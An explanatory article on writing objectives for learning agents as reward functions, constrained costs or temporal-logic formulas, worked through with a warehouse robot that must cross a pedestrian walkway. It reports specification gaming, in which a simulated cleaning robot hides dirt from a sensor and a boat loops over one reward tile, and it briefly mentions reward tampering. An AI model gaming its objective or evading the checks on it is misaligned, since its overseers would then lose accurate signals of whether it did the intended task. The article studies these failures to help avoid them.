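# Writing objectives for learning systems as logical formulas or cost functions, and why they miss what was meant

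## What is a specification, and where can it part from what was meant?

A specification is a written, checkable statement of what a system should do. For machines that learn their behaviour, it is usually a function or a logical formula. The function gives each step of the machine's behaviour a number, and is called a reward function if training aims to raise that number or a cost function if training aims to lower it. The formula, such as "the robot is never on the walkway while a person is on it", is either true or false of a given run. A set of tests that a program must pass is also a specification. Anyone with a full record of what the machine did can work out whether it met the specification, or how well, without asking the person who wrote it.

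A machine can satisfy a specification without doing what the people who wrote it wanted, because the intended behaviour includes much that they took for granted and some things they never considered.

People also use the word more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "behaviour specification" for documents, some of them public, in which AI companies set out how a model should behave in various situations. These documents are mostly prose, and deciding whether a model has complied takes judgement. A formula or reward function can be evaluated without judgement, which makes it usable for automatic training but also means that no reader is there to catch a badly chosen term.

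The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity until its owner is bankrupt, with a stock of bottles nobody will buy. He also feared that a machine that learns from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wished. Before starting a machine too fast for people to interrupt, Wiener advised making sure that its aim is the one people actually have, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

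### The warehouse robot

Consider a robot that collects a box from the shelves of a warehouse and takes it to a packing bench on the far side of the floor. A yellow-painted walkway for pedestrians runs between the two, so the robot has to cross it on every trip. The manager's instruction is to deliver the box without endangering anyone. A new employee would need no further explanation. Yet the manager and the staff also want the following, and would probably not think to write it down:

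- The box arrives undamaged, and it is the right box.
- The robot does not brush past people at full speed, even if it never touches them.
- It does not park on the walkway or in front of the fire exit while it waits for its next job.
- It does not shove a pallet onto the walkway to clear its own lane.
- If dust covers the camera, it treats the walkway as occupied.
- A worker who steps off the yellow paint to pick up a glove still counts as a pedestrian.
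- It stops when somebody waves at it to stop, and does not plan its routes around the people most likely to wave.
- It does deliver, sooner or later. A robot that stays in its charging dock endangers nobody.

The list has no natural end. Another hour on the warehouse floor would add to it, and so would the first week of operation.

### How a machine learns from a number

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error, using numerical feedback. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation. For the robot, the state is its position, its battery charge, whether it holds the box and where the people are. The agent then takes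 an action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, usually written π. A policy may be a lookup table or a large neural network, and it may assign probabilities to several actions instead of choosing one. The sequence of states and actions that a policy produces is called a trajectory.

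A Markov decision process is the mathematical model of this loop. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and a function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the description of the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the description omits whether the robot has picked up its box, it is not Markov, because the same move at the packing bench earns a reward on some trips and nothing on others. This requirement makes objectives about order, such as "look before crossing", harder to express, because a snapshot of the floor does not show whether the robot has looked.

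Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes out the probability of a whole trajectory τ. With the rewards left aside, it is a product of alternating factors:

p(τ) = p₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here p₀ gives the probability of each starting state. Training changes only the π factors. The p factors describe the warehouse, such as how the wheels grip and when people come through the door. So the same policy can behave quite differently on another floor, or on the same floor during the Christmas rush.

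The goal of training is to increase the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, averaged over random outcomes. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

Suppose the robot receives +20 on delivery and −1 for every step it takes, with no discount. Driving straight across takes 12 steps, for a return of 8. Waiting for a pedestrian to pass adds 5 steps and lowers the return to 3. A learning algorithm starts from a policy that acts more or less at random, compares the resulting returns, and makes the actions with higher returns more likely. With these rewards, the robot becomes less likely to wait.

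No one ever shows the robot the correct action. Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, gives this as a difference from supervised learning, where each training example includes the right answer. Training therefore depends heavily on the reward, and two trajectories with the same return count as equally good, whatever else happened in them.

### The wish, the blueprint and the behaviour

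In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Building Safe Artificial Intelligence*, the first post on a new research blog. It sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, as Vika reported in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018). A workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR adopted these categories the following year. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* describes specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does.

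The DeepMind post distinguished between the ideal specification (the wish), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour). Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully matches what the designer wants: the mug gets to its place within a certain time, and nothing breaks. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps an expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot does.

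The three can diverge even without a machine. Rudner and Toner describe an organisation whose leaders want employees to understand a topic better. So the leaders require them to attend one training session a year, and the employees sit through it but mostly ignore it.

The term "revealed specification" is used in slightly different ways. Rudner and Toner use it for the observed behaviour itself. In the original scheme, it means the objective that one would infer from the behaviour, and that inference can be wrong. For example, a robot that always halts for warehouse staff may be responding to people or, if all the staff wear orange vests, to the colour orange.

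In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had already made part of the distinction exact. They built a set of small simulated worlds, each with two scoring rules. One is the usual reward function, and the other is a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures how well the agent does what the designers intended. If the two functions differ, Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem. If the functions agree and the agent still does badly, they call it a robustness problem. The method depends on the worlds being small enough for a designer to write the ideal specification in a few lines of code. The warehouse manager has no such function to consult and has only a growing list.

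### Three gaps

Things can go wrong between the wish and the blueprint, and between the blueprint and the behaviour. But the blueprint covers a lot. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, count the training environment, the reward function and the learning algorithm as parts of the specification. When people state an objective as a formula, a person or program must also turn it into numbers that an agent can learn from, and those numbers may not agree with the formula. This step falls inside the blueprint, so it is clearer to split the blueprint there and speak of three gaps.

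**The writing gap** is the difference between the intention and the written objective. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which deals with software that AI agents write, calls it the requirement gap and traces it to omission, ambiguity, conflict or change. All four occur in the warehouse. The manager omits the fire exit. "Endangering" could mean hitting someone or nearly hitting someone. The packers want their boxes quickly, but the people on the walkway want plenty of space, and this conflict raises Kenton and colleagues' question of whose wishes should count at all. The wishes also change. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, people often find out what they want only by using the thing they asked for, so a written requirement is at best a partial snapshot.

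**The translation gap** lies between the written objective and the training signal. A formula is true or false of a whole run, while a learning algorithm usually works from a number at every step. Suppose the rule is that the robot must never be on the walkway while a person is on it, and the training signal is a penalty whenever the camera detects a person within two metres of a robot on the walkway. If the robot is on the walkway with someone who is at the far end or hidden behind a pallet, it breaks the rule but receives no penalty. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* describes a close counterpart, which it calls the evaluation gap, where a check accepts a program that violates the stated requirements.

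The same work describes a model gap between the designers' model of the environment and the real world. In reinforcement learning, that model is often a simulator. If simulated pedestrians always jump aside, the learner never receives the penalty for collisions, even if the penalty is specified correctly. Writing the objective as a reward function from the start therefore shrinks the translation gap but does not close it, because the rewards in training still depend on particular sensors and a particular simulated floor.

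**The learning gap** lies between the training signal and the learned behaviour. Training covers a limited range of situations, and a policy that earns a high return in all of them may do anything elsewhere.

Two terms name the best-known faults. Misspecification is a difference between the written objective and the intended one that changes which behaviour counts as better; it belongs to the writing gap. Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations by a system whose training objective was correct, and it belongs to the learning gap. (Specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome, is what tends to follow when an agent optimises a misspecified objective hard.)

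The clause about which behaviour counts as better matters because every written objective is incomplete and most omissions do no harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether an incomplete specification is unsafe depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. A reward function can safely ignore the fire exit if no route passes it. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of the policies. The delivery reward of +20 with −1 per step is misspecified, however, because it ranks cutting across a pedestrian's path (8) above waiting (3), and the manager would prefer waiting.

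In goal misgeneralisation, the system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, and that its behaviour fit some other goal instead of the intended one. A robot that has learned to yield to orange vests, and drives smoothly and on schedule at a visitor in a grey coat, meets this definition. A robot that spins in circles when the lighting changes has also failed to generalise, but it does not meet the definition because it is no longer competent. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally or desire anything.

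The literature uses "underspecification" in different senses. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralisation to an *underspecified* objective, meaning that several goals fit the training data equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "under-specification" to mean that the designers left something out, which is a common cause of misspecification. The vest case is underspecified only in the first sense, because the reward function penalises hitting anyone but no training episode includes a person in a grey coat.

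Many researchers use two categories instead of three. Outer alignment means that the objective used in training captures what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained system still pursues that objective when conditions differ from training. A bad translation of a correct formula into a reward then counts as an outer failure, just as a wrong formula does, because the learner gets a wrong reward either way. The two-category scheme therefore hides the fact that the formula was right. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* raises a more basic objection, quoting the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as saying that one cannot, in general, label one part of a system outer alignment and another part inner. It also argues that making an agent pursue exactly what its grading procedure rewards is unnecessary, and might be harder than the whole original problem.

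This seems right as a warning about analysing finished systems. Reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the channel that delivers its reward, is hard to classify as either a bad objective or bad generalisation, and one system can have both problems at once. A division by stages of work is easier to defend, because writing a formula, converting it into rewards and training on them are separate jobs, and each produces something that people can compare with what came before.

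Engineers already divide their checks in a similar way. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, distinguishes validation, which checks whether a specification meets the needs of users, developers or society, from verification, which checks whether the system meets the specification. Validation therefore checks for the writing gap. Verification covers the other two gaps together, and someone who doesn't know what the manager wanted can carry it out.

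Suppose, finally, that the robot runs over a worker's foot. The reward function may have left people out, or it may have included a penalty that relied on a detector that missed anyone crouching. Perhaps the penalty worked throughout training, but the staff there wore orange vests and the robot learned to yield to vests. Or a wheel may have slipped on a wet patch, in which case neither the objective nor the learning was at fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that investigators trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of them before they blame the objective. This matters because each cause needs a different repair. Rewording the rule won't fix a robot that learned to yield to vests, and training with more varied simulated pedestrians won't help if the reward function ignores them.

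## How is an objective written as a reward or cost function?

Training ranks policies by their expected return. With rₜ as the reward at step t and γ as the discount factor, the expected return of a policy π is the average, written E, of the discounted return in brackets:

J(π) = E[ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The best policy is the one with the highest J. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that changing J usually changes how the policies are ranked. If J ranks them badly, a better learning algorithm does not correct the ranking.

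Control engineers and people who plan robot motion usually work with costs. As Knox and colleagues note, cost in this sense is reward multiplied by −1. A penalty of 4 for driving onto the walkway gives the same objective whether the manager enters it as a cost of 4 or a reward of −4. A cost differs from a negative reward only when the designer keeps it out of the reward, totals it separately and sets a limit on that total.

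The choice between bonuses and penalties matters if an episode can end early. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent may delay the end of an episode to collect more bonuses, or hurry towards it to escape further penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a subtler problem in a training method that scales down rewards as a violation makes termination more likely. The same factor scales down the penalties, so the worst violations add almost no further penalty. To avoid this, the designers made every term zero or positive, and rewarded smooth movement instead of penalising jerky movement.

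### The discount factor

Rewards are usually discounted to keep their sum finite when a task has no end and to favour reaching the goal sooner, reasons that have little to do with safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) gives both reasons and adds that a low γ makes the agent short-sighted, while γ = 1 can make learning unstable. Ideally the task would determine γ, but according to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), practitioners lower it because neural networks then learn more reliably, even when the objective itself includes no discounting.

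The choice of γ still changes which policy is best. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and one policy succeeds at once 80% of the time, while another always succeeds but takes ten steps longer. The first policy's expected return is 0.80 for either value of γ considered here. The second policy's is about 0.90 with γ = 0.99, which makes it the better policy, but only about 0.60 with γ = 0.95.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used this effect on purpose in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models on mathematics problems and discounted the reward for a correct answer according to the length of the reasoning. On a set of school problems, one model's average response fell from 218 to 170 tokens (the word fragments such models produce), while its accuracy stayed at 91%. They had to choose γ carefully, because too low a value shortens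 the responses but makes them less accurate.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose the manager opens a detour round the end of the walkway, so that the robot no longer has to cross it. Delivery is worth 10, and there is no charge per step. The short route enters the walkway at step 3 and delivers at step 5. The long route stays off the walkway and delivers at step 15. If p is the penalty for entering, the two returns are:

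short route: 10γ⁵ − pγ³

long route: 10γ¹⁵

The long route wins when p is greater than 10(γ² − γ¹²).

| Discount factor γ | Short route, before any penalty | Long route | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.90 | 2.06 | 5.28 |
| 0.95 | 7.74 | 4.63 | 3.62 |
| 0.99 | 9.51 | 8.60 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

Say the manager sets the penalty at 2, which looks reasonable next to a delivery worth 10. With γ = 0.99, the best policy goes around the walkway. If an engineer then lowers γ to 0.95 because training is unstable, the best policy drives across the walkway on every trip. This puts pedestrians at risk, even though the penalty is the same and nobody has decided that their safety matters less.

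Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, computed a similar threshold for a teaching example, a small grid with a goal worth 10 and two pits that also end the episode. With γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 0.1 per step, the best policy heads for a pit once the reward for falling in exceeds 7.774. Such a threshold describes only the best policy, which training may not find. When the reward for falling in was 5, the best policy was still to go to the goal, but the trained agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs because it kept finding the nearer pit before it had learned about the goal.

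Setting the penalty as high as 1,000 causes problems, partly because real robots have accidents. If the long route carries a 1% chance of skidding onto the walkway at step 3, a penalty of 1,000 lowers its expected return by about 8.6 at γ = 0.95. This makes the return negative, so the robot does best by staying in its dock. *CSPO* (2026) notes that very large penalties also make the training signal noisier and can produce overly cautious behaviour.

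### Many wishes, many weights

A designer with several requirements has to find several weights that work together. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, all seven runs met it. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of 49 runs met both and still performed well at the main task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did.

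A weight that works in one setting may also fail in another. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, studied controllers that heat and cool buildings cheaply while keeping rooms comfortable. Whether the weight protects comfort depends on the shadow price, the saving from relaxing the comfort requirement by one unit. (In the warehouse, the shadow price of one walkway entry at γ = 0.95 is 3.62.) If the weight on comfort is below the shadow price, the controller gives up comfort to save energy. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the extreme case, where the weight is so low that the cheapest policy is not to heat at all.

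The shadow price varied with building and climate. Chen and colleagues tuned the weight on 30 scenarios, where the best value did very slightly better than a strict comfort limit. On 48 new buildings, the same weight did 3.9% worse than the limit overall and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A lower weight did 7.5% worse than the limit on the tuning scenarios and 379% worse on the new buildings.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add an objection about accountability. A weight sets how a requirement trades off against everything else, and the level of compliance is whatever results. Lowering the weight relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for mere preferences, which do not include keeping people from being run over. The building study supports them on preferences. When Chen and colleagues rescored their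 runs as if comfort mattered much less, penalties beat the strict limit by up to 28%.

### A limit instead of a weight

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the cost separate. Besides the reward r, each step has a cost c, and the designer states how much expected cost is acceptable:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected discounted sum of the costs, and d is the limit on J_C. There may be several costs, each with its own limit.

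Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, so a common method turns the limit back into a price. It introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is zero or positive, and trains the agent on the combined reward r − λc. After each round of training, it adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit d and falls when the agent is safely inside it, which lets the reward regain its influence. The designer chooses d, and the algorithm searches for the weight.

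In the warehouse, let c be 1 whenever the robot enters the walkway, and let d be 0. This rules out the short route for any discount γ between 0 and 1. The discount still affects how large the multiplier must be before the robot switches to the long route. It must exceed 3.62 if γ is 0.95, but only 0.94 if γ is 0.99.

Suppose the manager instead tolerates one shortcut in ten trips, which makes the limit d about 0.086 when γ is 0.95. The best policy is then to take the shortcut at random on a tenth of the trips, but no fixed penalty makes it the only best policy. The robot always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 3.62 and never takes it if the penalty is above 3.62. At exactly 3.62, every mixture of the two does equally well.

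Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that it does. They keep updating the multipliers while the agent runs and let the policy respond to them. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the resulting behaviour meets the constraints in the long run and comes close to the best possible return. With this method, the warehouse robot would take the shortcut whenever the multiplier had fallen low enough.

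### What a limit leaves open

The limit applies to the average cost over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times that limit.

They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that steer round hazards, again with a cost limit of 25. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, but one algorithm averaged 19 on one task, within the limit, and 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. Tightening the constraints on the hazard courses made the robots nearly useless at their task before it made the worst episodes acceptable. On some simulated running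 tasks, which assigned a cost for exceeding a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within the cost limit and kept a high return.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) constrains the probability that an AI agent overspends its budget, which a penalty on spending does not directly control.

Discounting can also affect the cost. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) points out that a discounted measure of risk gives more weight to errors in the near future. At γ = 0.95, a collision fifty steps away counts for about 8% as much as a collision now. The limit may need converting too. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) divides a permitted rate of dangerous actions by 1 − γ to get a discounted limit, d, so a rate of 10% at γ = 0.99 becomes d = 10. Lowering γ to 0.95 while leaving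 d at 10 would raise the permitted rate to 50%. Roy and colleagues avoid this by making each cost 1 or 0 and limiting its undiscounted average over steps, so the limit is a frequency people can read.

Someone must still define the cost, and a definition such as "entered the walkway" forbids a harmless crossing at midnight but misses a robot that brushes past a packer elsewhere on the floor. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small gridworld in which a robot could dispose of dirt or hide it from a sensor under a rug. Osei put a cost on covering dirt and on still holding undelivered dirt at the end, using a fixed weight instead of an adjustable multiplier. With the help of some demonstrations, the trained robot stopped covering dirt and disposed of two of the four pieces, while the earlier robot had disposed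 of none. Osei could prove that the cost measured the cheating exactly because those were the only two ways to cheat, but the warehouse manager has no complete list of the ways a robot could cheat.

### Hints that do not change the goal

If only delivery earns a reward, a robot that starts by moving at random may take a very long time to earn anything. Designers therefore add hints, such as a bonus for moving towards the bench. This is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 published driving projects they examined.

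When extra rewards meant to guide learning are poorly designed, a system can learn to collect them instead of doing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

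The warehouse robot can get stuck in the same kind of loop. Suppose it gets a bonus of 2 for each step closer to the bench and nothing for a step away, with γ = 0.95, and it is now one step from the bench. If the next reward is not discounted, delivering at once earns 12, which is 10 for the box and 2 for the last step. Rolling away and back forever earns 2 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 19.5, so the best policy never delivers the box.

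Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add hints safely. The designer gives each state s a potential φ(s), a rough measure of how promising it is, and adds this hint to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

When the hints are added up over a whole trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel. The first step adds γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀), the second adds γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁), and so on. With the discount counted from the first reward, the hints over T steps add up to γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The hints therefore shift every policy's return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

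For the robot near the bench, suppose the potential is −2 times its distance from the bench. The last step to the bench then earns a hint of 2. Rolling back and forth forever also earns hints worth 2 in total, so the reward of 10 for delivery makes delivering the better choice. The hints also leave the penalty threshold at 3.62. The condition about endings still matters, because if a time limit stops the robot in mid-floor, where the potential is not zero, the total depends on where it stopped, and the hints can change the ranking.

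Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. The guarantee covers only the final ranking of policies, and a badly chosen potential can slow learning. Klassen (2016) explains in slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each state, but a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train an agent. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such hints affect learning in the same way as starting the agent with better initial estimates of how much each action is worth. They therefore preserve the reward's faults as well as its merits. With γ at 0.95 and a penalty of 2, good hints may help the robot learn sooner to cut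 across the walkway.

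## How is an objective written as a logical formula?

A formula in temporal logic is a statement about a whole run of a system. It combines basic facts, such as "the robot is on the walkway", with operators such as "always" and "eventually". It contains no weights or discount factor. The usual measure of a policy is its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run under that policy makes the formula true.

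### The case against hand-made rewards

Several researchers who brought formulas into reinforcement learning did so because they saw problems with rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) object that designers build rewards by hand, and that the policy with the highest return is not guaranteed to carry out the task. They repeat the example of an office robot that earns a reward for each mess it clears up, and so may learn to make messes first. In *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) call weighted sums "semantically ambiguous" because their meaning depends on the weights. The walkway penalty of 2 is ambiguous too, since with it the robot went round the walkway at one discount factor and straight across it at another.

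Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, want a task description that works in every environment, as a program works on every input. They show with a small example that rewards can fail this test. An agent must reach a goal without ever touching a bad state, and it has two actions. Action A always reaches the goal but passes through a bad state for one step on the way. Action B usually reaches the goal cleanly, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there for ever. Only B has any chance of doing the task, so B is the right choice for every p below 1. Now let the goal be worth 1, let each step in a bad state cost r, and let the discount factor be 0.8. B has the higher return only if

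r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

The 5 is the discounted length of an endless stay, 1/(1 − 0.8). If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. If the floor is more slippery and p is 0.3, no penalty works, even though the task is the same, because the agent prefers one certain bad step to an average of 1.5.

The formula for the task is "not bad until goal", whatever p is. Littman and colleagues attribute the formula's success to a bit of memory that records whether the agent has already touched a bad state. A reward that used the same memory, and was given at the goal only if the agent had touched no bad state, would also pass the test. Rewards as such are therefore not necessarily at fault.

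Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function both states the task and guides the learner towards it. A formula only states the task, so nobody has to distort that statement to make learning easier. Littman and colleagues concede that rewards suit problems where every outcome has a value in one unit, such as money, time or energy. The difficulty starts when a designer has to assign a number to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Shao (2025), in the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, likewise recommends formulas for qualitative objectives.

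### Linear temporal logic, operator by operator

Linear temporal logic (LTL) dates from the 1970s, when computer scientists wanted to state and check how programs should behave. Its smallest parts are propositions, which are true or false at each step. The symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine them, and four operators refer to time:

| Formula | Name | True at a given step if |
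|---|---|---|
| X a | next | a is true at the following step |
| G a | always | a is true at this step and at every later one |
| F a | eventually | a is true at this step or at some later one |
| a U b | until | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that |

In LTL, a run goes on forever, and a formula is true of the run if it is true at the first step. In the warehouse, G(waved_at → X stopped) means that whenever somebody waves at the robot, it has stopped by the next step. The formula ¬in_walkway U looked means that the robot stays off the walkway until it has looked. It also requires the robot to look at some point, which a reader could easily miss.

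The formal definitions, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) give them in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, need only X and U. Write w for the run, w[i:] for the part of it from step i onwards, and ⊨ for "satisfies":

w ⊨ X φ if w[1:] ⊨ φ

w ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a j ≥ 0 such that w[j:] ⊨ ψ, and w[k:] ⊨ φ for every k < j

The formula F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ. For example, a robot is always safe if there is no time at which it is unsafe.

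Three standard control problems have short formulas. In cart-pole, a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole from falling, and the objective is G up. In mountain car, a car has to climb out of a valley, and the objective is F goal. This formula sets no deadline and allows the car to roll back down afterwards. In pendulum swing-up, a pendulum has to swing up and stay there. The objective is F G up, which means that from some step onwards the pendulum is always up. It may fall any finite number of times before then. The order of the operators matters, because G F up means only that the pendulum always comes up again, and a pendulum that spins forever would satisfy it.

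Nesting also expresses order, which a snapshot of the warehouse floor cannot show. F(has_box ∧ F at_bench) requires the robot to have the box at some point and to be at the bench then or later. Alechina and Logan, in their lecture slides *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, nest operators in the same way for a boat race, one of the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues. The boat earns a reward whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and it learns to shuttle back and forth over one tile instead of going round the course. Their formula has a clause for each of the four tiles, beginning with G(up → X(¬up U right)). After the "up" tile, the boat must not touch it again until it has reached the "right" tile, which rules out the shuttling.

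### The warehouse rule

The manager's instruction, to deliver the box without endangering anyone, becomes

F delivered ∧ G ¬(person ∧ in_walkway)

Here "person" means that somebody is on the walkway and "in_walkway" means that the robot is. The robot must deliver at some point, and it must never be on the walkway at the same time as a person. Jothimurugan and colleagues write almost the same formula for a warehouse robot that must reach a target and avoid obstacles.

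A robot that maximizes its probability of satisfying the formula leaves its dock even when the detour carries a 1% risk of a skid, whereas the penalty of 1,000 keeps it in the dock. The detour satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.99, while staying in the dock satisfies it with probability 0 because the box never arrives.

The same arithmetic can favor a policy that endangers people on the walkway. Suppose that on a crowded day every route has a 95% chance of breaking the safety rule. Setting out then has a 5% chance of satisfying the formula and staying in the dock still has none, so the best policy is to set out. The "and" in the formula gives safety no priority over delivery. The manager would have to add that priority by separately limiting the probability of breaking the safety rule, much like the cost limits in constrained training. The formula also treats all violations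 alike. Once the robot has broken the rule, nothing it does later can make the formula true, so careful and reckless behavior count as equally bad for the rest of that run.

The formula still leaves out the fire exit, the damaged box and the rest of the manager's list. Ambadkar (2026) writes in the thesis summary *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that coarse or under-specified formulas often limit the practical use of this approach.

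### When can an observer tell whether a formula holds?

A run in LTL is infinite, but anyone checking one sees only a finite part of it. Yang and colleagues use an established system that classifies formulas by what one can prove from such a part.

A safety formula requires that something bad never happens. One bad step proves it false, but no finite record proves it true. A guarantee formula requires that something good happens at least once, so one good step proves it true. No finite record proves it false, since a robot that has not delivered after a million steps may deliver at the next one. A finite-horizon formula, which Yang and colleagues call finitary, has a fixed number H such that the first H steps always determine whether the formula is true.

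| Formula | Class | Can a finite record prove it true? | Can a finite record prove it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G up | safety | no | yes, at the first fall |
| F goal | guarantee | yes, on arrival | no |
| F G up | persistence | no | no |
| F delivered ∧ G ¬(person ∧ in_walkway) | obligation | no | yes, if the robot breaks the safety rule |
| up ∧ X up | finite-horizon | yes, by the second step | yes, by the second step |

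Only the formula in the last row fixes in advance how long the checker must watch. The arrival that proves F goal may come at any time or never. The warehouse rule combines a guarantee with a safety requirement. Even a perfect delivery cannot prove that the rule holds, because the robot might still roll onto an occupied walkway later.

The manager can make the rule finite-horizon by asking for delivery within 200 steps and no violation during those steps. LTL can express this, but the formula is long. Yang and colleagues note that "a holds for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 terms. Writing it out may be worthwhile, because they also proved that finite-horizon formulas are the only ones for which a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy in every environment after a limited amount of experience.

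### Logics for runs that end

Training usually proceeds in episodes, and Alechina and Logan suggest that LTL over finite paths suits these better. "Always" then means until the end of the episode, and "eventually" means before the end. Li, Vasile and Belta designed one such logic, truncated linear temporal logic, for runs of any finite length. They decided against a logic that requires a time limit on every operator, because a designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to guess how long each stage should take, and a bad guess could make a capable robot fail the formula.

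A formula can change meaning when it is applied to finite runs instead of endless ones. In a finite episode, F G up is true whenever the pendulum is up at the last step, because "from now on" then covers only that step. A pendulum that happens to swing through the top as the episode ends satisfies it. This affects one of Li, Vasile and Belta's tasks, in which a simulated arm has to reach a goal, stay there and avoid obstacles. They describe the goal requirement as "eventually always stay at goal", but over their 200-step episodes that part of the formula requires only that the arm is at the goal at the end.

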